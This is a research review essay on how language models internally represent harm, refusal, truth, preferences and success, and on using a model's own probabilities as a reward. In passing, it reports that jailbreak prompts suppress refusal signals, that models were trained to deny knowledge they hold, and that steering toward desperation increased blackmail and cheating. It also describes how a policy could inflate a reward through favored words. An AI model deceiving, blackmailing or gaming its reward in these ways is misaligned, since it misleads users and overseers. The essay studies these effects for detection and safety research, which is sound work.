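At each position, they formed one cluster from harmful instructions that the model refused and another from harmless instructions that it accepted. These clusters differ in both harm and refusal, so the model's mistakes are needed to tell the two apart. At the end of the instruction, harmful instructions that the model accepted tended to fall near the harmful cluster, and harmless instructions that it refused tended to fall near the harmless one. At the end of the input, instructions instead grouped by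 whether the model was about to refuse.

The harmfulness direction is the average hidden state for harmful instructions minus the average for harmless ones, taken at the end of the instruction. The refusal direction is the same difference taken at the end of the input. People must supply the two sets of prompts. *HARC* (2026), which uses the same two directions, takes 300 prompts of each kind. Zhao and colleagues report that the cosine between the directions is only about 0.1 in Llama 2, so the two are nearly perpendicular.

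Steering the model along either direction makes it refuse harmless requests. To tell the directions apart, Zhao and colleagues designed a "reply inversion" task. The prompt describes a user's request and asks whether it could cause harm, and the model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. This reverses the usual pattern, in which "Certainly" begins a helpful reply and "No" sounds like a refusal.

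| Request | Answer without steering | Steering along harmfulness | Steering toward refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (toward harmful) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (toward harmless) | No |

The cake example is weak evidence about the refusal direction on its own, because the answer was already "No" and steering toward refusal could hardly change it. The bomb example is more informative because steering toward refusal makes the model answer that the request could not cause harm, which is the opposite of what a direction for harm should do. The refusal direction seems to promote words of refusal whatever they mean in context. There may also be more than one such direction, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes four that produce different styles of refusal.

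The strongest evidence that a model's internal judgment can differ from its behavior comes from changing the behavior by training. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the internal reading of harm barely changed. Some prompts that get around safety training also lower the internal reading of refusal while leaving the harm reading high. A detector built from the harm reading did about as well as the dedicated classifier Llama Guard 3 8B, and sometimes better.

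The reading could still reflect dangerous-sounding words rather than harm. The harmless requests that the model refused are some evidence against this. Models presumably refuse such requests because they sound dangerous, yet the hidden states for these requests were close to those for other harmless requests. A stricter test would compare harmful and harmless requests with wording as similar as possible.

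The two readings can also differ while the model is writing. *HARC* tested aligned models from five families and found that a model's hidden states register harmful content as the model produces it, even when they did not register the request as harmful. This is less surprising given that the harmful text is by then part of the model's input.

Models that behave alike can also differ internally. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to versions of Qwen1.5, some of which had earlier been trained on harmful material. They translated the models' hidden states into words from the vocabulary. Judges who did not know which model the words came from then sorted them by whether they expressed harmful goals and methods or recognized a hazard. All the versions behaved equally safely, but harmful goals and methods generally remained more accessible in those previously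 trained on harmful material. The method measures what a model could readily express rather than what it judges to be harmful, but the result shows that refusals alone are weak evidence of a model's internal state.

### Before safety training

The models in the harmfulness experiments had all been through post-training, which could have created the harmfulness direction. Even without that training, base models refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for chat models, according to the forum post *Base LLMs refuse too*. Both refused 3% of harmless requests. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the same direction affected refusals before and after chat training, and a direction taken from the chat model could change refusals in the base model.

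The base models may have learned this from text written by AI assistants. *Base LLMs refuse too* found evidence against the idea that chat training reinforces an existing mechanism in LLaMA 1 7B, which was trained on data from before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. One reader of the post also doubted that the newer models were really base models. Another commenter noted that Qwen2's developers had included instruction data and synthetic text from Qwen1.5 in its training, and suspected the same of Qwen1.5.

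These results concern refusal, but a model could represent harm long before it learns to refuse. In Ai2's Olmo 3 7B, a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests already exists late in pretraining, and it can modestly steer the finished assistant's refusals. Directions taken after post-training steer them much more effectively. Pretraining therefore seems to supply some of the harmfulness direction, while post-training changes it and connects it more closely to refusal. Running the reply-inversion task on a base model with no assistant text in its training data would test whether the direction already acts as a judgment of harm.

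### Models trained to answer wrongly for Bob

Training can also make a model's output wrong. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight base models separately on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. The models were Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and six sizes of Pythia, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a wrong but systematic rule when it mentioned Bob.

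On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, so he accepts 25 + 31 = 66 and rejects 56. When asked whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, he answers based on whether it is in the Eastern Hemisphere.

Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the one the model will give, so a probe could learn to detect either. In Bob's prompts, the two often differ. The researchers measured how far the probe closed the gap between Bob's answers and correct ones:

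share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

All three terms are AUROCs for identifying the correct answer. The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was 0.53, the ceiling 0.87 and the best probe 0.79, so the best probe recovered about three quarters of the gap.

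Probes worked best on the middle layers. Early layers contained little information about the answer, and probes on later layers sometimes followed Bob's answer. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer where a probe achieved at least 95% of its best improvement over guessing on the kind of prompts it was trained on. The pattern across layers fits the idea that a model works out the right answer once and then adjusts it for the character who is speaking. The right answer was still available in the last layer, where a probe trained on correct labels for Bob's prompts had an AUROC of 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's. The later layers hold both answers, so a probe trained only on Alice's prompts can pick up the wrong one.

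Some of Bob's mistakes require the model to work out the right answer first. For example, it probably has to compute the correct sum to accept one whose first digit is one too high. But a model can tell whether a city is in the Eastern Hemisphere without working out whether it is in the Northern one, and the best probe in the harder test still recovered 92% of the gap on that task. The same probe recovered only 40% on science questions, where Bob accepts any answer that appears in an accompanying passage.

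The experiment gives less evidence about what pretraining provides, because fine-tuning on Alice's prompts taught the models to give correct answers. The fine-tuning method also changes relatively little in the model. When the researchers instead fine-tuned all the parameters, the share recovered by the best probe fell from 76% to 69%, averaged over the models they had the resources to train this way. More extensive training might make the correct answer harder to find, as Cooney's results with lie detectors also suggest.

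The probes also needed correct labels. Contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction without labels, recovered 54% of the gap in the harder test when trained only on Alice's easy questions. When trained on all the prompts, including Bob's, it recovered 15%, even though the researchers used correct labels to decide which end of its scale meant "true". A method without labels would have to work on such a mixture, because nobody would know in advance which prompts lead the model to answer wrongly.

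### Whose preference a probe finds

In the quirky models, the correct answer stays largely the same whether the prompt names Alice or Bob. Preferences are a harder case, because a character's preferences are supposed to change with the character. The research post *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes experiments on the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma-3-27B. The model saw two tasks at a time and chose which to complete. The 10,000 tasks included ordinary user requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. From the choices, the experimenter calculated a score μ for each task so that

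P(choose A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two tasks with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a task one point higher has a chance of about 84%.

The experimenter then trained a probe to predict each task's score from the model's hidden state after the model read only that task. The labels came from the model's own choices, so no human ratings were needed. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.86 on new tasks and 0.82 on topics held out of the probe's training. A much simpler model that represents only the task's text reached 0.35 on held-out topics, so the probe detects more than a task's topic.

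Changing the model's role changed the probe's score. Prompts gave the model a love or hatred of cheese, cats or other subjects that were not in the probe's training data. On tasks about those subjects, changes in the probe's score and the model's choices had a correlation of 0.95. If the probe had found a preference that the model held in every role, its score should have stayed the same while the choices changed.

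However, the probe worked better for some characters than for others. Trained on the model's default persona, it predicted the choices of a practical Midwesterner (correlation 0.74) and a devotee of beauty (0.73) quite well. The correlation fell to 0.38 for a villain and to −0.16 for a sadist, whose favorite tasks were harmful requests. The sadist's correlation should have been clearly positive if the probe tracked the current character's preferences, and would probably have been strongly negative if it tracked the default persona's, because the sadist's preferences were nearly the reverse.

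A probe trained on the villain predicted the sadist's choices much better, with a correlation of 0.68. Training on four personas instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, raised the average correlation on other personas from 0.49 to 0.71. The model seems to reuse part of its representation for related characters, but it does not appear to place every character's preferences on a single scale.

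The experimenter also trained a probe on hidden states from the base version of Gemma. On topics left out of training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.63 with the scores. It fell furthest behind the instruction-tuned version's probe on harmful requests, other sensitive topics, mathematics and coding. But the scores came from the instruction-tuned model's choices, so the result shows only that pretraining leaves information that can be used to predict what an assistant will prefer. It does not show that the base model has preferences.

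The post suggests two explanations. Pretraining may teach a model to represent what its current role values, and post-training may reuse that ability for the assistant. Alternatively, the base model may represent only descriptive facts that tend to accompany value, as an animal could represent "this leads to food" without wanting food.

Research on emotions raises the same question of whose state a researcher has found. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews a study in which Anthropic researchers extracted directions for 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a chat model, as it read stories. The model used different directions for the current speaker's emotions and the other speaker's, but the researchers found none reserved for the assistant. It used the same directions for the assistant, the user and fictional characters. Williams argues that experiments of this kind do not adequately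 distinguish a state like pleasure from preferring something, judging its value, attributing a feeling to someone or playing a role.

On this evidence, the simulation view describes preferences and emotions better than it describes facts. Even the negative result for the sadist doesn't show that the model has values of its own, because the assistant is a character too.

### Whether an attempt is going well

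A model may also evaluate its own work in progress. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked inside Qwen3-8B, a post-trained model, for an estimate of whether its current approach would succeed. They used 300 conversations in which the model has to discover a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs. The user replies +1 if a rewrite satisfies the rule and −1 if it doesn't. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the conversations, so no human had to rate the rewrites.

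Suppose the model discovers that the rule is to include a dash and rewrites a sentence about lunch as "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." The researchers subtracted the average hidden state before the dash from the average after it, then averaged the differences over all the conversations. The resulting direction separated the same two parts of new paragraphs, written under rules that weren't used to build it, with an AUROC above 0.95. That test alone is weak, because the text after the dash is also nearer the end of the paragraph.

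Tests on other tasks were more convincing. Qwen3-8B attempted 455 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and was then asked whether each answer was correct. The reading just before this verdict separated confident verdicts from unconfident ones with an AUROC above 0.75. While the model worked on a problem, the reading dropped just before words such as "Wait", when the model reconsidered its approach. Steering toward high value made the model more likely to predict that it would succeed and less likely to reconsider. Steering toward low value had the opposite effects.

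In these tests the internal reading agrees with the verdict and with what the model does next, but it doesn't always track the quality of the work. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of preferred and rejected answers to train 50 models to choose a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. After training, the preferred word had the highest value reading in 36% of trials, up from 21%, which is about chance. When they then asked 20 of the models to use their preferred words as names in computer programs, the models wrote fewer comments, as they did when steered toward high value.

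Calling a variable "grapefruit" does not make a program more likely to work. If engineers used this reading as a reward, a policy could learn to increase its reward by using favored words. The example shows how easily training can create such an association.

Jiang and colleagues did not establish whether the axis comes from pretraining. In Qwen3-8B, requests to extract information in a fixed format had high readings and politically sensitive questions had low ones, but the base model did not show these trends. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* offers some evidence of an earlier origin. In that work, researchers trained language models to navigate mazes by reinforcement learning and extracted directions for rewarded and punished paths. Steering along the punishment direction produced negative self-reports on tasks unrelated to the maze.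 They conclude that reinforcement learning draws on an estimate, already present in the base model, of how well things are going relative to the system's goals. A base model may therefore contain a general representation of success and failure that post-training connects to the assistant's tasks.

### Detecting a property without controlling it

Steering a model along a direction can change its verdict without changing its behavior in the same way. Bajwa and Poesio tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with directions for deception, sycophancy and high stakes (situations with serious consequences). To measure the effect on the verdict, they had the model read a finished conversation, steered it only on the conversation's tokens, and asked whether the conversation had the property. To measure the effect on behavior, they steered the model while it wrote its own reply, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated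 from 1 to 10 how strongly the reply showed the property.

The best high-stakes probe had an AUROC of 0.77 on real conversations unlike the training examples. The strongest steering moved the model's verdict on low-stakes conversations by 1.34 times the usual gap between low and high stakes, but it raised the rating of the model's replies only from 1.67 to 2.38. Steering toward deception on role-play scenarios moved the verdict by up to 0.35 of the gap and changed the ratings, which started at 6.7, by at most 1.3 points.

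In one case, a setting raised the sycophancy rating on arithmetic questions from about 1 to 9.42 but made the model less likely to call a finished conversation sycophantic. The replies also became much less coherent under that setting, so the change is hard to interpret.

The gap between verdict and behavior does not always appear. On high-stakes conversations similar to the training examples, steering raised the AI rating from 4.08 to 7.54. In the Anthropic study that Williams reviews, steering Claude toward desperation increased blackmail and cheating on tasks. Bajwa and Poesio tested one model with only 24 replies per setting, and did not check the AI ratings against human ones.

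One explanation for the gap is that recognizing deception and deciding to deceive are different processes. Coming to believe that a conversation is deceptive doesn't make a person want to lie. Another explanation is that steering is too crude. The best layers for steering high stakes and sycophancy came well before the best layers for detecting them, and the strongest steering often made the text worse before it changed the behavior.

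The Gemma experiments found a smaller gap of the same kind, in which the preference direction contributed to the model's choices but did not control them. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports that adding the direction to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from those of the other changed the probability of choosing a task by about 17%, counting only pairs on which the model's choice already varied. Steering had no clear effect on answers to open-ended questions, such as how the model felt.

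A direction that fails to steer a model can still be useful as a detector. Engineers monitoring a model for deception need the detector to stay accurate, but the direction it uses doesn't have to cause the deception. Using the detector's output as a reward doesn't require successful steering either, because reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters rather than adding a direction to its hidden states. However, the detector must stay accurate as those parameters change.

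### Asking the question another way

A skeptic could accept these results and still deny that the judgment is hidden, because a different prompt may elicit it. The chat model that complies with a harmful request may answer correctly when asked whether the request could cause harm. The quirky model that gives a wrong answer for Bob will usually give the right one if the prompt names Alice. On the hardest questions, reading Alice's answers works better than applying the best probe to Bob's, with AUROCs of about 0.87 and 0.79 respectively.

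A model trained to deny having certain information may still reveal it in its output. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it when asked directly. One model, for example, wrote replies that fit a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers compared methods that read only a model's output with methods that examine its internals. In every setting, the most effective methods read only the output. They gave the model the opening of a text and let it continue, and the continuation revealed the knowledge.

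This is a strong reply to the claim that the judgment can be found only in hidden states, but the model's behavior in one context still conflicts with its judgment in another. The problem of choosing a prompt also remains. Someone who didn't know about Alice and Bob would see the model answer the same question in two ways, with no indication of which answer to trust.

A probe can help with that choice if it was trained on questions whose answers people can check, but people could also use those answers to find the most reliable prompt. Internal readings may have a clearer advantage in detecting that something is wrong. Mallen and colleagues recorded the probes' scores across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the scores were on harder ones. This method could flag a suspect answer but could not identify the right one. Without any examples of Bob's prompts, its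 best version distinguished his hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95.

The experiments on harm and on quirky models compare an internal reading with what the model does in a particular context. This is a weaker test than Gekhman and colleagues' standard for hidden knowledge. Asking for the model's verdict with a better prompt can narrow or close the gap between the two, and using that verdict as a reward would have the practical advantage of not needing a probe.

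## Using the model's own probabilities as a reward

A base model assigns a probability to every possible response, and these probabilities can be used without the labels a probe needs or the well-chosen prompt a verdict needs. Li and colleagues, whose theory underlies the probability view, turn them into what they call the endogenous reward. Their short derivation shows what this reward can measure.

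### From logits to a reward

Imagine a writer who chooses one token at a time and earns a reward r(s, a) for adding token a to the text so far, s. The writer also earns a bonus for being unpredictable, and a number α sets its size. The soft Q-value Q(s, a) is the reward for writing a now plus everything the writer could still earn by choosing as well as possible afterward. The writer's best strategy is then to choose tokens with probability

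π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / α) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b) / α).

With α = 1, this is the formula a language model uses to turn logits into probabilities. We can therefore read the model's logits as the soft Q-values of a writer whose best strategy is to write as the model does.

To recover the reward, let V(s) = α log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b) / α), which is the total the writer can expect to earn from s onward. Adding a to s produces a longer text s′, so Q(s, a) must equal r(s, a) + V(s′). Rearranging gives

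r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′).

This step is the inverse soft Bellman operator. The Bellman equation computes Q-values from rewards, and its inverse computes rewards from Q-values.

Li and colleagues then connect this reward to pretraining. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the writers of the training text did as well as possible compared with the best strategy for that reward. This reduces to maximizing the sum of Q(s, a) − V(s) over every token in the training text. Since Q(s, a) − V(s) equals α log π(a | s), maximizing the sum is ordinary next-token prediction.

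### What the reward favors

The same identity shows what the reward adds up to. Replacing Q(s, a) with α log π(a | s) + V(s) gives

r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′).

When we sum this over a response y to a prompt x, each V in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The value after the last token is zero, because there is nothing left to earn. The total is

R(x, y) = α log π(y | x) + V(x).

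V(x) depends only on the prompt, so it can't affect which of two responses to that prompt scores higher. The endogenous reward therefore ranks responses by how likely the model is to write them. Because this ranking is part of the model's generative behavior, it can't conflict with that behavior.

Suppose one response has five tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, and another has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.6. Their log-probabilities are 5 × log 0.5 = −3.47 and 10 × log 0.6 = −5.11, so the shorter response gets the higher reward. This would be true even if the shorter response were evasive and the longer one were a correct explanation. Averaging the log-probabilities over tokens would reverse the order, but the derivation gives a sum.

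In their experiments, Li and colleagues give later tokens less weight instead of using the plain sum, on the grounds that earlier tokens influence later ones. In their training run, the weight fell by 5% with each token, so the first 50 tokens of a long response carried about 92% of the total weight. The 300th token had less than a millionth of the first token's weight. The final answer to a long mathematics problem therefore hardly affected the reward.

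Unequal weights also stop the V terms from canceling. The remainder depends on the overall level of the logits, which next-token prediction doesn't fix, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. So the experiments test a variant of the reward in the proof.

Training on the plain sum would make the policy favor the base model's most likely responses even more strongly. Engineers usually penalize a policy for moving away from the model it started from, with a coefficient β setting the strength of the penalty. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that when the reward is a response's log-probability, the best policy under this penalty raises the base model's probabilities to a power and rescales them. For the reward above, that power is 1 + α/β. If α and β are equal, the power is 2, so a response that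 was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. With α = 1 and β = 0.01, the coefficient that Li and colleagues used, the power would be 101, and the policy would almost always give the most likely response.

A second round of training would add nothing because, as Li and colleagues point out, the trained policy is already optimal for the reward one could extract from it.

### Whether likely text is good text

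The algebra works for any network. Even an untrained network with random logits is the ideal writer for a reward that gives high scores to its gibberish. The endogenous reward is connected to quality only if the writers were close to optimal for the true reward, apart from the variety that the bonus encourages, and this assumption is already doubtful for web text.

Under this assumption, the difference in quality between two responses equals α times the difference in their log-probabilities under the human writers. Li and colleagues use this to bound how far a model can fall short of the writers. If the writers' and the base model's log-probabilities for any token after any text differ by at most ε, and the response is H tokens long, the bound for the base model is proportional to H²ε, because small errors accumulate as it writes. The bound for a policy trained on the endogenous reward is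 proportional to Hε.

This result is weaker than it seems because both amounts are upper limits, so the trained policy has the better guarantee but might still perform worse. ε also covers every possible text, including text unlike the training data, where the gap could be large.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) acknowledges that it isn't clear in advance whether a model's more likely responses are better, but takes the success of earlier self-training methods as strong evidence that they are. The best support comes from mathematics. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Karan and Du sampled whole answers from a base model's distribution raised to a power. Raising it to the fourth power, for example, makes an answer that was three times as likely as another 81 times as likely. The method needed no training or external reward, and the model's single-attempt accuracy was about as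 high as after reinforcement learning, and sometimes higher.

Later results are more mixed. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested the same method on base models, using the fourth power. The method raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 2.35 to 3.5 percentage points. On the harder AIME 2025, it raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy from 9.58% to 13.75%, but choosing the most likely token at every step gave 13.33%. Reinforcement learning outperformed the sampling method by about 5 to 14 points across four combinations of model and test.

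The sampling method only approximates the sharpened distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, instead trained base models to match that distribution much more closely. The gains were noisy and appeared only for certain models and tasks. If log-probability were a good measure of quality, a closer match should have produced more reliable gains.

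The assumption looks less plausible outside mathematics. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier findings that human writing is not the text a model considers most probable, and that generated text gets worse when its probability is very high or very low. The finding about human writing is compatible with the assumption, since a writer rewarded for variety would not always choose the most likely words either. But the drop in quality at very high probability is incompatible with the assumption, which implies that the most probable text should be the best.

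### Asking whether a response is correct

The probability a model assigns to "Yes" when asked for a verdict on a response can also serve as a reward. Li and colleagues treat this as a special case of the endogenous reward, where the scored text is the single token "Yes" and the prompt is everything before it.

This is algebraically right, but it joins two quantities that can differ widely, the probability of the response given the question and the probability of "Yes" given the question, the response and a request for a verdict. Suppose a base model asked for the capital of Australia gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 and "Canberra" 0.3. When asked whether each answer is correct, it might give "Yes" a probability of 0.2 for Sydney and 0.9 for Canberra. These numbers are invented, but the rules of probability allow them. The policy would learn to say Sydney if the reward were based on likelihood,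 but Canberra if it were based on the verdict.

The derivation could ignore the prompt because V(x) cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. That step also fails here, because each response is inside its own prompt and V(x) differs between them. Engineers therefore have to omit V(x), which leaves only the verdict from the first section. That verdict depends on how the model represents the finished response.

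The verdict depends partly on likelihood. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models asked to rate text overrated likely text and underrated unlikely text. But according to *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable while barely increasing its preference for predictable writing when it judges.

Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on RM-Bench, a benchmark where a reward model must pick the better of two responses. In its hard pairs, the better response has the plainer style. The table gives accuracy in percent and includes only the best of the four trained reward models they listed.

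| Reward | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Asking for a yes-or-no verdict | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |
| Best trained reward model | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |

The endogenous reward, which requires no reward training, matched a model trained on preference data. However, its advantage came entirely from chat. It was only slightly better than guessing on mathematics and code, where correctness matters most. On the hard pairs it did no better than guessing, while the verdict was right 57.8% of the time. Likelihood seems to depend more on style than the verdict does.

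The benchmark is also weak evidence about pretraining, because both training-free methods used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model. Post-training raises the probability of the kinds of responses people prefer, so the model's likelihoods already contain some of the information in human ratings. Running the same test on the base version would show how much of the 70.2% depends on post-training.

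The reward also changed with the instructions. Li and colleagues used a dataset of preferences from four fields and gave the model a different prompt for each. The reward picked the preferred response in 76.89% of academic examples with the academic prompt, but in only 30.41% with the entertainment prompt. They see this as an advantage because users could adapt the reward to their own values. The result also fits the simulation view, in which a likelihood reflects what a certain kind of writer would produce.

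### Gains from random rewards

The main evidence about a base model comes from a training run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was pretrained with an emphasis on mathematics. One copy of the model was trained, and a frozen copy supplied the endogenous reward. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. The gain was largest on Minerva (10.7 points) and smallest on AIME 2024 (1.4 points). On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 63.0% to 67.4%.

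Such gains are hard to interpret in this particular model. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained it with several rewards that contained little or no information about the right answer. Its accuracy on MATH-500 started at 49.4% and rose by the following amounts:

| Response earns a reward if | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| its answer matches a wrong answer that the model often gives | 24.1 |
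| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it puts any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding the model for agreeing with its own majority answer, a self-made label, added 27.1 points. If random rewards can add 21.4 points, a gain of 4.4 points on the same test is weak evidence that the endogenous reward measures anything useful. The starting scores differ because the model is very sensitive to its prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a prompt irrelevant to the task improved the model's MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4 points without any training.

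Shao and colleagues looked for habits that the random reward might have strengthened. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run it. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training on random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to more than 90%. Just making every solution begin with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. So the model already had a better strategy, and both ways of making it more common improved the score.

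It is less obvious how random rewards could make it more common. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each problem and compares each reward with the group's average, so the effects of random rewards should cancel out. Shao and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability relative to its old value. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1, but a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, so clipping favors what the model already does often. When they removed clipping, whether the model improved depended on chance.

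The endogenous reward is designed to push the policy toward responses that the base model already favors, and clipping seems to do the same as a side effect. This helps if those responses happen to be better. The two methods may strengthen different behaviors, though. In the one example that Li and colleagues print, the untrained model switched to Python and then produced nonsense, while the trained model solved the problem in plain steps.

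Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in rewards, describes two explanations besides clipping. One is that the model had seen the test problems during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The other is that strong models of any family improve under random rewards, because the clipping effect is too small to matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) favors the memory explanation, in which training causes the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

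Shao and colleagues found that random rewards usually failed to help Llama and OLMo models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that they can help at least some versions. In one experiment, a version of OLMo-2 was trained with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. When a written instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the random tokens, the model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics to learn from, so the model must already have had the ability.

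AIME 2025 is a better test because its problems were written after the training data for these models was collected. On that test, rewards for correct answers clearly outperformed the other rewards, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Li and colleagues did not use AIME 2025 and compared their trained model only with the untrained one. Repeating their training with random rewards instead of the endogenous reward would show how much of the 5.8-point average gain depends on the endogenous reward.

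### Reading hidden states or probabilities

If the likelihood of a response is a poor measure of its quality, the hidden state after the response may be a better one. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared reward models of both kinds. An explicit reward model multiplies the hidden state at the end of a response by a learned direction, as a probe does. An implicit reward model uses probabilities:

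r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where π_ref is the model before training and β is now just a fixed scale. Each pair of reward models started from the same language model and learned from the same labeled preferences, so these are not unsupervised methods. The implicit reward also differs from raw likelihood, because it measures how much training has changed the probability of a response.

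Razin and colleagues demonstrated a consequence of that difference with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but finding one is thought to be hard. They trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B, a base model, to tell valid routes from invalid ones. On new networks, the implicit model was right 99.3% of the time and the explicit one 98.0%. But the implicit model never produced a valid route when it had to write one.

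This is possible because the reward is a ratio. If training raises the probability of a valid route from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ and doesn't change the probabilities of invalid routes, the valid route gets a clearly higher reward, but in practice the model will still never write it. A model's probabilities can therefore contain a judgment that its samples don't show. Finding that judgment requires a second set of probabilities for comparison. In this case, the judgment came from labeled examples.

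Implicit reward models did much worse than explicit ones when the wording changed. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues wrote four preferred responses that agreed with a statement and four rejected responses that disagreed. They used these to train both kinds of reward model from four small language models, two base and two instruction-tuned. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, while the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

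Guessing would have given 50%, so training had taught the implicit models to prefer the wrong paraphrases. Because probabilities must add up to 1, raising the probability of "I agree" takes some probability away from other likely ways to begin the same reply, such as "Certainly". When training lowers the probability of "I disagree", some of that probability moves to other ways of disagreeing. In an explicit model, paraphrases have similar hidden states, so they get similar rewards.

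Razin and colleagues also ran larger tests on six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit (hidden states) | Implicit (probabilities) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat preferences | New chat responses | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| Chat preferences | Chat responses, paraphrased or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| Chat preferences | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
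| Mathematics preferences | New responses of the same kind | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Mathematics preferences | A different mathematics set | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Mathematics preferences | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

Rewards read from hidden states worked better than rewards from probabilities when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. When the subject changed, probabilities worked as well or better, and Razin and colleagues don't fully explain why. Generalization to new wording is therefore a reason to read rewards from hidden states, but generalization to new subjects is not.

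In their tests, a reward based on asking the model whether a response is good behaved like an explicit reward. That makes sense, because the margin between "Yes" and "No" is also a dot product between a hidden state and a direction. The weakness seems to come from scoring the response's own words. This weakness remained when they left out π_ref, which makes the result more relevant to the endogenous reward. A base model without this training would not have learned the wrong paraphrases in this way, but its likelihoods still depend on wording.

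### Values that come with the base model

Even a reward model trained on human preferences keeps some of the value biases of the base model it started from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They used questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the reward each model gave to every token in its vocabulary as an answer.

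They then compared words in two categories from psychology. Agency words concern individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success", and communion words concern relationships, such as "love" and "family". Across 27 positive questions, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for 27 questions about the worst thing ever. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers from a Gemma reward model included five communion words and no agency words, while those from a Llama reward model included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

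The same difference appeared in the next-token probabilities of the instruction-tuned models, and in those of the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. So at least part of it was there before any post-training. To see how large it was, Christian and colleagues treated the difference between two models as an implicit reward. A plain log-ratio gives extreme scores to junk tokens that neither model would write, so they weighted it by the average probability:

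score = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p),

where p and q are the probabilities that the two models give to a token. Between the instruction-tuned versions of the two small models, "Freedom" had the highest score of about 85,500 tokens on the Llama side. On the Gemma side, only a formatting mark was more extreme than "Love". "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models they tried, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

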